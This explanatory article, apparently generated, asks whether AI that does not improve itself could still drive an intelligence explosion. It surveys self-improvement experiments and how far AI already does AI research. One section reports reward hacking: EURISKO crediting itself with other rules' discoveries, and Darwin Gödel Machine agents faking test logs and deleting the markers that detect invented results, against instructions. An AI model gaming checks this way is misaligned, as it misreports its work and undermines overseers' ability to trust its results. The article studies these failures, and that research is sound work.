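# Can AI that does not improve on its own still cause an intelligence explosion?

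## What do self-improvement, autonomy and intelligence explosion mean here?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Discussions of it today usually start from general AI (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, including AI research, about as well as a skilled person. A common claim is that today's AI gets better only when someone outside it does the work, but that a general AI would in time improve itself, and an explosion would follow.

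The claim is hard to assess because "improve itself" and "outside" each have more than one meaning, and people switch meanings without noticing.

### How a model gets better

Most leading AI systems are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine the system's output for any input, and they are set through training rather than by hand. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, underlies almost all modern AI, according to *How does AI learn?*, an introduction from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety.

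The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, the first stage of training a large model, in which developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower material, test it, and repeat the process until it meets their specification.

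After that the weights normally stay fixed. A million conversations later, the numbers are the same. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction sits in the text of that conversation, which the model processes afresh for every reply, and a new conversation starts without it. The company may save conversations as training data for a later version, but that is the company's doing. (A few systems do alter parts of themselves.)

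A better model usually appears because a company decides to make one. Its staff choose the data and tests, set aside the chips and start the training run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two jobs. It reports on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Here, "outside effort" means everything a model needs from beyond itself to get better: goals, data, tests, computing power, research work and permission.

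### Good's argument

Good's reasoning is short enough to set out whole:

1. Suppose that an "ultraintelligent machine" exists, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

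The third step relies on the unstated premise that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine (or at least built whatever did), so anything far better than people at design should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step is weaker. J. Storrs Hall, in *Self-Improving AI* (2007), pointed out that human intelligence might be enough to create an artificial equal, and that equal might create another, without either being capable of unlimited improvement. Whether the rounds of improvement speed up or eventually stop depends on whether each gain in research ability is enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the next advance.

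The four steps describe what the machine could do, not what it wants. This is clearer in the lecture where Good first sketched the idea, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine that "can be put to work designing an even better machine". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, identifies this as a description of what Good later called the intelligence explosion. The phrase "put to work" implies that someone else gives the machine the task. A company could assign the machine to design its replacement, then build that replacement and assign it the same job. Even if each machine sat idle until it was given instructions, the sequence would still be the one Good described, though it would be slower.

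Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity", thought Good had missed the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he objected that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He may be right about a machine so much more intelligent than us, but this is a prediction about how the machine would behave, and the argument for an explosion does not depend on it.

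The argument also assumes a more capable machine than it needs. A machine that outdid everyone at chess, poetry and law would not help build better machines unless it could also do AI research, and a machine no better than a skilled researcher might be enough if it ran in many copies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This is why the argument now usually starts from general AI rather than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

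### Three things called self-improvement

The idea of an AI that works on itself, rather than waiting for instructions as Good's machine can, comes in large part from Eliezer Yudkowsky's concept of a "seed AI". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines this as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". "Recursive" means that each improved version is better at producing the next improvement.

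LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes a stricter version, a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". In Yudkowsky's 2002 account, however, a young seed AI depends on outside help. It is too weak to understand its whole design, so it begins by improving small parts of itself, and programmers supply clear measures of whether a change has helped. True recursive self-improvement comes only after the AI has achieved general intelligence.

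Seed AI is an ambitious form of *self-modification*, in which a system changes its own code or weights and keeps running. Self-modification is not rare, and it does not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If someone applies it to its own source code, it might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Yampolskiy reserves "recursive self-improvement" for software that improves its own ability to improve, and in 2015 knew of no working example.

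People use the same phrase for *building a successor*, where an AI designs and trains a new system and the old one stays as it was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark according to Fortune (2026), applies "recursive self-improvement" to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The essay adds that "we are not there yet."

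Neural networks would more naturally improve by training a new model than by editing their own code. A language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which training produces. The source code that runs the model is small by comparison, and editing it would more readily make the model faster or cheaper to run than more intelligent. To produce a much better model, a model would probably have to do what its makers do: gather data, run experiments, and train something new. Yampolskiy noticed that the word "self" fits this process awkwardly. If each generation replaces most of the code, it is unclear what has improved "itself", and it may be more accurate to say that one system is trying to create a different one that serves the same goals better.

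Finally, there is *the research organisation that improves its AI with AI*. The whole system of people, software, models and chips gets better, and no single part needs to be able to improve itself. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the technology theorist Eric Drexler calls this "systemic" recursive improvement and contrasts it with the older idea of a single entity modifying itself.

Drexler's example of how it works has little to do with intelligence. Training a neural network requires calculating how the error changes as each weight changes. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each family of models, which was slow and error-prone. The software library Theano and its successors automated the derivations, and neural networks went from a specialism to something a wide range of people could use. When AI tools do such chores, and the research they speed up yields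 better tools, the process feeds back on itself. Drexler argues that no single tool needs to be general, since coordinating the tools is another task to automate.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy allowed for a hybrid of human scientists and AI as "indirect" recursive improvement, but did not count the research of 2015 because the scientists were not getting any smarter. Toner and colleagues report a similar split over today's use of AI tools in the laboratory. Some observers think these tools look like the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others consider them about as significant as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

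For an intelligence explosion, what the process is called matters less than whether it creates feedback. Good's argument requires that better AI leads to better AI design. Any of the three arrangements could in principle provide this feedback, though only self-modification involves a system that alters itself.

### Autonomy, and whose effort is outside

"Autonomy" can mean carrying out a task without supervision or deciding which task to do. AI companies usually mean the first. In one essay, for instance, Anthropic describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, while people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The common claim is about the second meaning. *Non-autonomous AI*, in this sense, works only on tasks it receives and does not start, direct or continue its own improvement. An agent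 that spends a whole day, unattended, speeding up a training program because an engineer asked for it is still non-autonomous.

Much of the dispute, though, comes from the word "outside". Effort can come from outside the *model*, which includes effort by other AI models, or from outside *AI* altogether, which means effort by people. The two were equivalent when people did all the research, but they no longer are. In a common technique called "LLM-as-a-judge", a large language model does grading that used to need human judgement. Toner and colleagues report that developers use it at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, among other things. When one model grades the training material for another, the second model improves through effort from outside itself, even though no person has done the grading.

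The claim that "today's AI never improves without outside effort" depends on what "outside" means. If it means outside the model, the claim is close to true of an ordinary chatbot, but it would also be close to true of a general AI, which would still need chips, electricity and, for many subjects, fresh data from the world. This dependence therefore doesn't distinguish general AI from today's systems. If "outside" means done by people, the claim is about the share of the work that people still do, which can shrink gradually without any model becoming a seed AI.

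An argument goes wrong when it begins with one meaning and ends with the other. If no model improves itself, it doesn't follow that people must do the improving. Conversely, a company whose AI writes most of its code may still depend on people to choose the goals, judge the results and approve the next training run. People who say AI cannot improve itself and people who say AI is already improving AI may well be describing the same laboratory.

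People would still disagree about an intelligence explosion even if these terms were clearly defined. Most workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues attribute this split to different assumptions about how AI research works, and warn that new data may not resolve it.

### Explosion and singularity

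People often treat "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as the same thing, but the second, taken strictly, is a much stronger idea. In mathematics, growth has a singularity when it becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that AI capability, on some measure, takes a year to double, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for endlessly many doublings is

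1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years,

so the curve shoots to infinity at the end of the second year. More generally, if the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of the last, with *q* below 1, the singularity arrives after 1/(1 − *q*) years. At *q* = 0.9 that is ten years. At *q* = 1 every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, and the singularity never arrives. Nothing physical becomes infinite, of course. A result like this means that the pace keeps rising until something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, gets in the way.

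In general use, "singularity" more loosely means change too fast to predict or control. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and Vinge's essay spread the term. By 2026 people used it even more loosely. In July of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and described the change as part of "one crazy exponential", though exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

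If automated research made AI progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, every six months would bring as much progress as five years did before. That would count as an intelligence explosion, even though progress would not keep accelerating. Forethought therefore separates the initial jump in speed from the question of whether progress would go on accelerating afterwards. It studies the *software intelligence explosion*, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. This restriction affects how fast an explosion could happen, because developers can copy new software in minutes, while chip factories take years to build.

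### The common claim in parts

With the terms fixed, the claim breaks into three parts, and different questions test each.

| Part of the claim | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Today's AI never improves without outside effort | Does any existing system improve without it? How much of the effort does AI already supply? |
| A general AI eventually would | Would a general AI set out to improve itself, or only do so when told? |
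| An explosion follows | What has to be true for the feedback to accelerate? Can it still explode if people keep part of the work? Could computing power, data or training time stop it? How long would it take after general AI arrives? |

The parts of the claim are connected by an assumption that people seldom state, which is that an intelligence explosion can't happen until an AI improves itself on its own initiative. Good's argument doesn't support this assumption. If a loop of AI tools can produce runaway improvement when none of the tools acts on its own, then the first part of the claim could be true, the second could be false, and an explosion could still happen.

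## Does today's AI ever improve without outside effort?

One working counterexample would refute the claim that today's AI never improves without outside effort. But outside effort has several parts, and a system can do without one of them while depending on all the others. The cases below are ordered from the shallowest change, notes stored outside the model, to the deepest, edits to its weights.

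### Notes kept outside the model

A language model often does better on a second try in the same conversation, or when it can reason for longer, but neither improvement carries over to later conversations.

Some improvement does last if the system saves text. In a 2023 method called Reflexion, the model writes a short note on what went wrong after each failed task, and the system adds these notes to the model's input when a similar task comes up. Reflexion solved 91% of the Python problems in a test called HumanEval, while the best earlier result was GPT-4's 80%, according to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The model's weights did not change, so deleting the notes would undo the gain.

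*Recursa* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a group of agents builds up a library of instructions, skills and memories from its own work. No stronger model writes the revisions, and the group then scores higher on tasks it didn't see while learning. The underlying model stays the same, though extending the process to it is "ongoing work".

Saved notes do improve a model's work, just as a good notebook makes someone better at a job. But they can only help the model do what it could already do with the right hint.

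### Self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) arguably changed its own weights, since it played all the games it was trained on. It started with random weights and the rules of Go. Before each move, a search program used the network to look several moves ahead, which produced better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better examples to train on. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

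This was a real feedback loop, but it didn't run away, and playing strength rose steeply and then flattened. The system's successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi, but it could only get better at board games. As 虎嗅网 points out, people had fixed the rules, reward, training procedure and evaluation beforehand, and AlphaZero could change none of them.

The method worked so well partly because the rules of Go make it easy to determine the winner of every game without error. Few subjects have a test that is this easy and reliable.

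### Training on its own answers

Mathematics and programming come fairly close, since a program can often check an answer. A 2022 method called STaR used this to train a language model on its own reasoning:

1. The model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers are known.
2. A program keeps only the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. Training on these attempts updates the weights.
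4. The updated model tries again, and the cycle repeats.

If the model gets every problem wrong, there are no correct answers to keep and the cycle cannot start. STaR therefore gives the model the right answer to a problem it has failed, has it work backwards to an explanation, and trains it on that explanation.

SPIN (2024) needs no new human labels. It trains a model to distinguish human-written answers from those written by an earlier version of itself. As the model's answers become more like the human ones, it has less difference to learn from, so the human examples limit how much it can improve.

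The gains from both methods last because they are in the model's weights. But people still supplied the problems or the example answers, and the training procedure did not change from round to round. 虎嗅网 notes as a further limit that a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves, and that there is no evidence that a model trained this way gets better at designing training.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

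An agent is a model plus a program around it, often called a harness. The harness gives the model its tools and controls what text it sees and when it tries again. Since the harness is ordinary code, an agent that can program can edit its own harness without a training run.

The idea behind this research is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" was a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are almost never feasible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

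1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few descendants.
2. The parent examines logs of its own performance and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents too, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops in score.

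Over eighty rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. The changes were the kind a good engineer might make, such as when the agent learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped when the agent ran on a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

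Scores are much higher with newer models. *递归自我改进*, 虎嗅网's November 2026 review of the field, cites a comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. The starting agent solved 60.0% of the tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's method reached 86.7%.

All the changes in the 2025 study were to the harness. The model inside it and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring stayed fixed.

Weco AI announced a system called AIDE² in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account in September. The system tries to improve an agent that does AI research engineering. That agent receives code and a way of scoring it, and edits the code to raise the score. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent under test works through a set of these tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier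 versions of the tested agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best version so far. The new version replaces the best one only if it earns a higher grade on data that the agent under test never sees.

The system ran for eight days without human intervention and kept seven of the 99 rewrites it produced. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which humans had spent two years engineering, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these involved speeding up progress on a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that was not among the tasks used for selection. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

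This is probably the best public example of improvement without outside effort, but the human-built production agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each rewrite built on the last one accepted, but the improved agent never took over the rewriting. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They did not come faster as the run went on, and there was no particular reason why they should, since the same agent did the rewriting throughout.

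### A model that edits its own weights

In some earlier systems, a model wrote its own training data and settings, but gradient descent still changed the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed that step. They gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights and blocked any code that would train it, so every new value had to come from the model's own reasoning.

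In each session the model receives a report of how it fails on a set of math problems. It can run up to 200 pieces of code to read and change a copy of its weights, and can run the network up to 20 times. It may use these runs to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems, or to examine the network's *hidden states*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

In one session, for example, the report showed that 80.5% of answers hit the length limit, while 96% of the completed answers were right. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and found a pattern that distinguished them. Its first edits, to late layers, made things worse. It then weakened the pattern by 5% in an early layer, which raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

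The largest gain came from a different session and a simpler edit. The model added 0.5 to one type of parameter in every layer of a certain kind. Fewer answers ran over the limit, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points to 63.8%. The change is permanent and requires no extra computation for later answers. The gain probably came from finishing more answers within the limit rather than from learning any new mathematics.

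Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion model broke itself and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If the ability depends on size, the leading models, which have far more than 27 billion weights, may be better at improving themselves.

Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but every session started again from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and the three edits it submitted happened to come in ascending order of accuracy. If the sessions were independent, that would happen by chance one time in six. Having the edited model run the next session on itself is still future work.

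### Who supplied the rest

In every case, people supplied the computing power and started the run. They also set the goal, the test and the limits.

| System | What lasted | Goal and test | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Notes outside the model | Solve programming problems; hidden tests of the code | Researchers' decision |
| AlphaGo Zero | Weights | Win at Go; the rules of the game | Researchers' decision |
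| STaR | Weights | Solve set problems; known answers | Researchers' decision |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Solve coding tasks; two benchmarks | 80 rounds |
| AIDE² | The agent's code | Do well on research tasks; hidden scores | 100 versions, with a budget for each task |
| Self-editing 27-billion model | Weights | Lose fewer answers to the length limit; known answers | Limits on runs and time, though the model could withdraw its edit |

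The table leaves out research work, where the systems became most independent. Weco's system found the seven improvements without staff reading the logs and suggesting them, and the 27-billion-parameter model picked which layer to change without being told.

### The test for recursion

A system that keeps getting better at its tasks may be no better at improving itself. To separate the two, write *A*ₖ for the system after *k* rounds and *U* for whatever procedure turns one version into the next:

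*A*ₖ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₖ, experience).

*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of progress by whether *U*, the procedure used in each round, changes. If *U* stays fixed, the system is only evolving. Recursive self-improvement requires the process to revise *U* as well. For an intelligence explosion, the new *U* must also be better than the old one.

A direct way to check is to give the old and new improvers each a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results.

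Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of this, which they call the "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 of the eight-day run in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge for three more runs. The average final grade was 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

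Comparing the improved agent with the human-built agent that produced it is the right way to decide whether to promote the improved one, but it doesn't show whether the agent at step 47 was better at making improvements than the simple agent at step 0. It may well have been, since it did the job about as well as a product of two years' engineering.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides more favourable evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the original agent did all the rewriting of the agents' code. Its early gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the better agents were also better at producing their successors. But the result may not extend far beyond programming. Rewriting an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting agents. A system that improved at chess or medical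 diagnosis would not get this benefit.

Another attempt, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), tested a simulated robot that could change only the text its language model reads. The robot performed better across tasks. It also adopted one change to its method of improving, but repeated runs did not show whether the new method was better.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field posted in late September, similarly concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, "in limited settings", improve how they produce later ones. It adds that existing studies have not shown that self-improvement can proceed without restriction or reliably accelerate.

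The same month, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-level roadmap, as CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported. Systems at the lowest level only execute improvements, according to a summary in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026). At level 2, a system finds its own strategies for improving, and at level 3 it decides what experience to gather. At level 5, the highest, the mechanism of improvement can itself change. 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026) puts most current systems at level 2 or 3.

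By these descriptions, AlphaGo Zero and STaR belong at level 1, because people wrote the whole procedure and the machine carried it out. AIDE² and the self-editing model are at level 2. The self-editing model also partly fits level 3, since it chose which practice problems to run and which hidden states to read, though only from what the researchers had given it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place, but level 2 seems fairer than level 5. Its agents rewrote the code that did the rewriting, which sounds like level 5, but they couldn't change the rules that decided which agents to develop and which to keep.

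### Why a faulty test limits the loop

All of these loops keep changes that raise a score. A change can raise the score by improving the system or by exploiting something the test doesn't check. The loops keep both kinds of change, and exploits are often easier to find.

In 1981, Douglas Lenat had a program called EURISKO that wrote and revised its own problem-solving rules. Each rule had a usefulness rating based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. One rule got a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

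Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes more elaborate cases in the system of that name. Sometimes an agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests the agent had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent treated its changes as tested. The researchers tried to fix this by rewarding agents for not inventing results. Some agents improved, but others removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results, despite instructions not to. One of these agents got a perfect score. The researchers noticed the removals because the archive records every change.

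Chance can do similar damage without any exploit. Suppose that a hundred rewrites are exactly as good as the original, and that the test's random error has a standard deviation of one point. The highest scorer will look about 2.5 points better than the original. In a loop, this lucky version becomes the starting point for the next round. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can throw off everything that follows. This is why results on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence of improvement than rising scores during the run.

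Hiding the test helps. On a separate set of tasks, writing fast code for graphics chips, the first AIDE² agent gamed the score in 55% of cases. The last did so less often, but still in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

AI grading saves human effort, but the grader then needs checking too. In the Meta-Rewarding method, a model judges its own answers and also judges those judgements. Over time, the judge drifted towards giving high scores, according to 虎嗅网.

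*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states this as a general law: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." On this view, AI can improve itself only in fields where something can check the results. The successes above are consistent with this, since they all come from games, mathematics, code or engineering tasks with a numerical score.

ELITE, a coding system from November 2026, is a possible exception. It combines the best parts of several rewrites by reading their code, without running each one on benchmark tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 85.6%, almost matching the Darwin Gödel Machine's method in about a ninth of the time. So a self-improvement loop may need far less testing than most of these systems use. But ELITE still checked that its code ran, and showing that the final agent performed well still required an outside benchmark.

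### How much of the claim survives

AI systems have found some of their own improvements. AlphaGo Zero found better ways to play Go, AIDE² found better ways to do research engineering, and a language model found a useful edit to its own weights. The claim that "today's AI never improves without outside effort" is therefore false if it means that people have to find the improvements, which is what those who make it usually mean. It is literally true of every case here, because people always provided the chips, the goal and the permission to run.

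People still decide what counts as better. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says this too, and adds that current systems also rely on people to design experiments. AIDE² has already weakened the second claim, at least for experiments on an agent's own code.

Someone has to write the rules of a game or build a benchmark only once, and can then use it to score millions of games or every rewrite in a run. Human effort per improvement can therefore become very small, without the total ever reaching zero. But once a system has mastered a test or learned to exploit its flaws, someone (or some other AI) has to make a new one.

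The claim that today's AI does not improve on its own is best supported when it refers to recursive improvement. No public experiment has shown a system that gets better at improving itself and therefore improves faster and faster. But these experiments are small, and most leave the underlying model unchanged. AI companies work on a much larger scale and use AI in the research that produces their next models.

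## How much of the outside effort does AI already supply?

Leading AI companies now give much of the work of building their next models to the models they already have. Public discussion often mixes up four measures of how much:

- the share of code that AI writes;
- the share of research and engineering work that AI completes with little supervision;
- output per researcher, meaning how much more people get done with AI than they would without it;
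- the pace of AI progress, meaning how fast new models improve on old ones.

Coding speed, researchers' output and the rate of AI progress can change by very different amounts, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and improving models takes computing power as well as researchers' work. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a small example. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve made one vital piece of code in the Gemini model 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

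### Code

As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of the code Claude writes. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Other companies describe the same shift in more general terms. Google, for example, has said that AI plays a part in "almost all work that involves writing code" (quoted in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

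AI can write a larger share of code without taking over any human work. Suppose engineers kept writing the same code as before, and AI added four lines for every one of theirs. AI would then write 80% of the code, and any gain would depend entirely on whether the extra lines were useful. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

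The amount of code is a bit more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count doesn't measure quality. Some of the code also does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody was going to spend that long on them, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

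### Work with little supervision

An engineer who tells an AI what to write, checks each piece and sends it back for changes is still doing much of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. Chan and colleagues report that the share Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

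Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Claude decides how to do that work, but a person still gives Claude direction. In the summer of 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, while people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the R&D.

One likely reason for the rise is that Claude got better at handling vague instructions. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging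 option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

Anthropic has also tried giving agents a whole research project. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model was expected to score at least as well as the weak model, and at most as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings, and closed 97%.

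The agents put in far more hours, though: 800 in total, while two people working a normal week would manage about 80. They also used about $18,000 worth of computing power, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear score to raise. The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 did well under the same condition.

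### Choosing what to try next

Much of research is deciding what to do after each experiment. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. At each of these moments, the researcher took an unproductive detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

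Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. At those moments, the best model of November 2025 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher went wrong in more than two thirds of decisions. So in early 2026, Claude was probably more useful for giving researchers a second opinion than for replacing them.

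Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But neither this result nor Anthropic's shows whether a model would pick questions worth asking. In the sessions Anthropic studied, work on a given problem was already under way.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its goals. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. An intern ordinarily investigates questions that someone else has chosen, whereas a researcher also helps choose them. Even the intern's work is still partly beyond current AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

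### Output per researcher

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the comparison.

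We have good reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) thinks programmers probably gain more from AI now, but its attempt to measure the change ran into problems. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour affected who took part, and participants who ran several agents at once could not reliably report how long each task took.

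An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, had similar weaknesses. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried a different approach that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Kwa (2026) began with the eightfold rise in code and asked what it implied for research output as a whole, using a standard formula from economics:

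output = (code)^β × (all other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half, and AI helped with nothing but code, output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, but Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about that trade-off. If extra code were of little use without more of everything else, researchers would have moved their time to other work. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would have spent more of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same rise.

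The eightfold figure is the weak point, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing and probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for both, the estimate fell to around 2, though Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

By October 2026, some Anthropic staff gave a much higher number in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. On average, respondents said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

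### The pace of progress inside Anthropic

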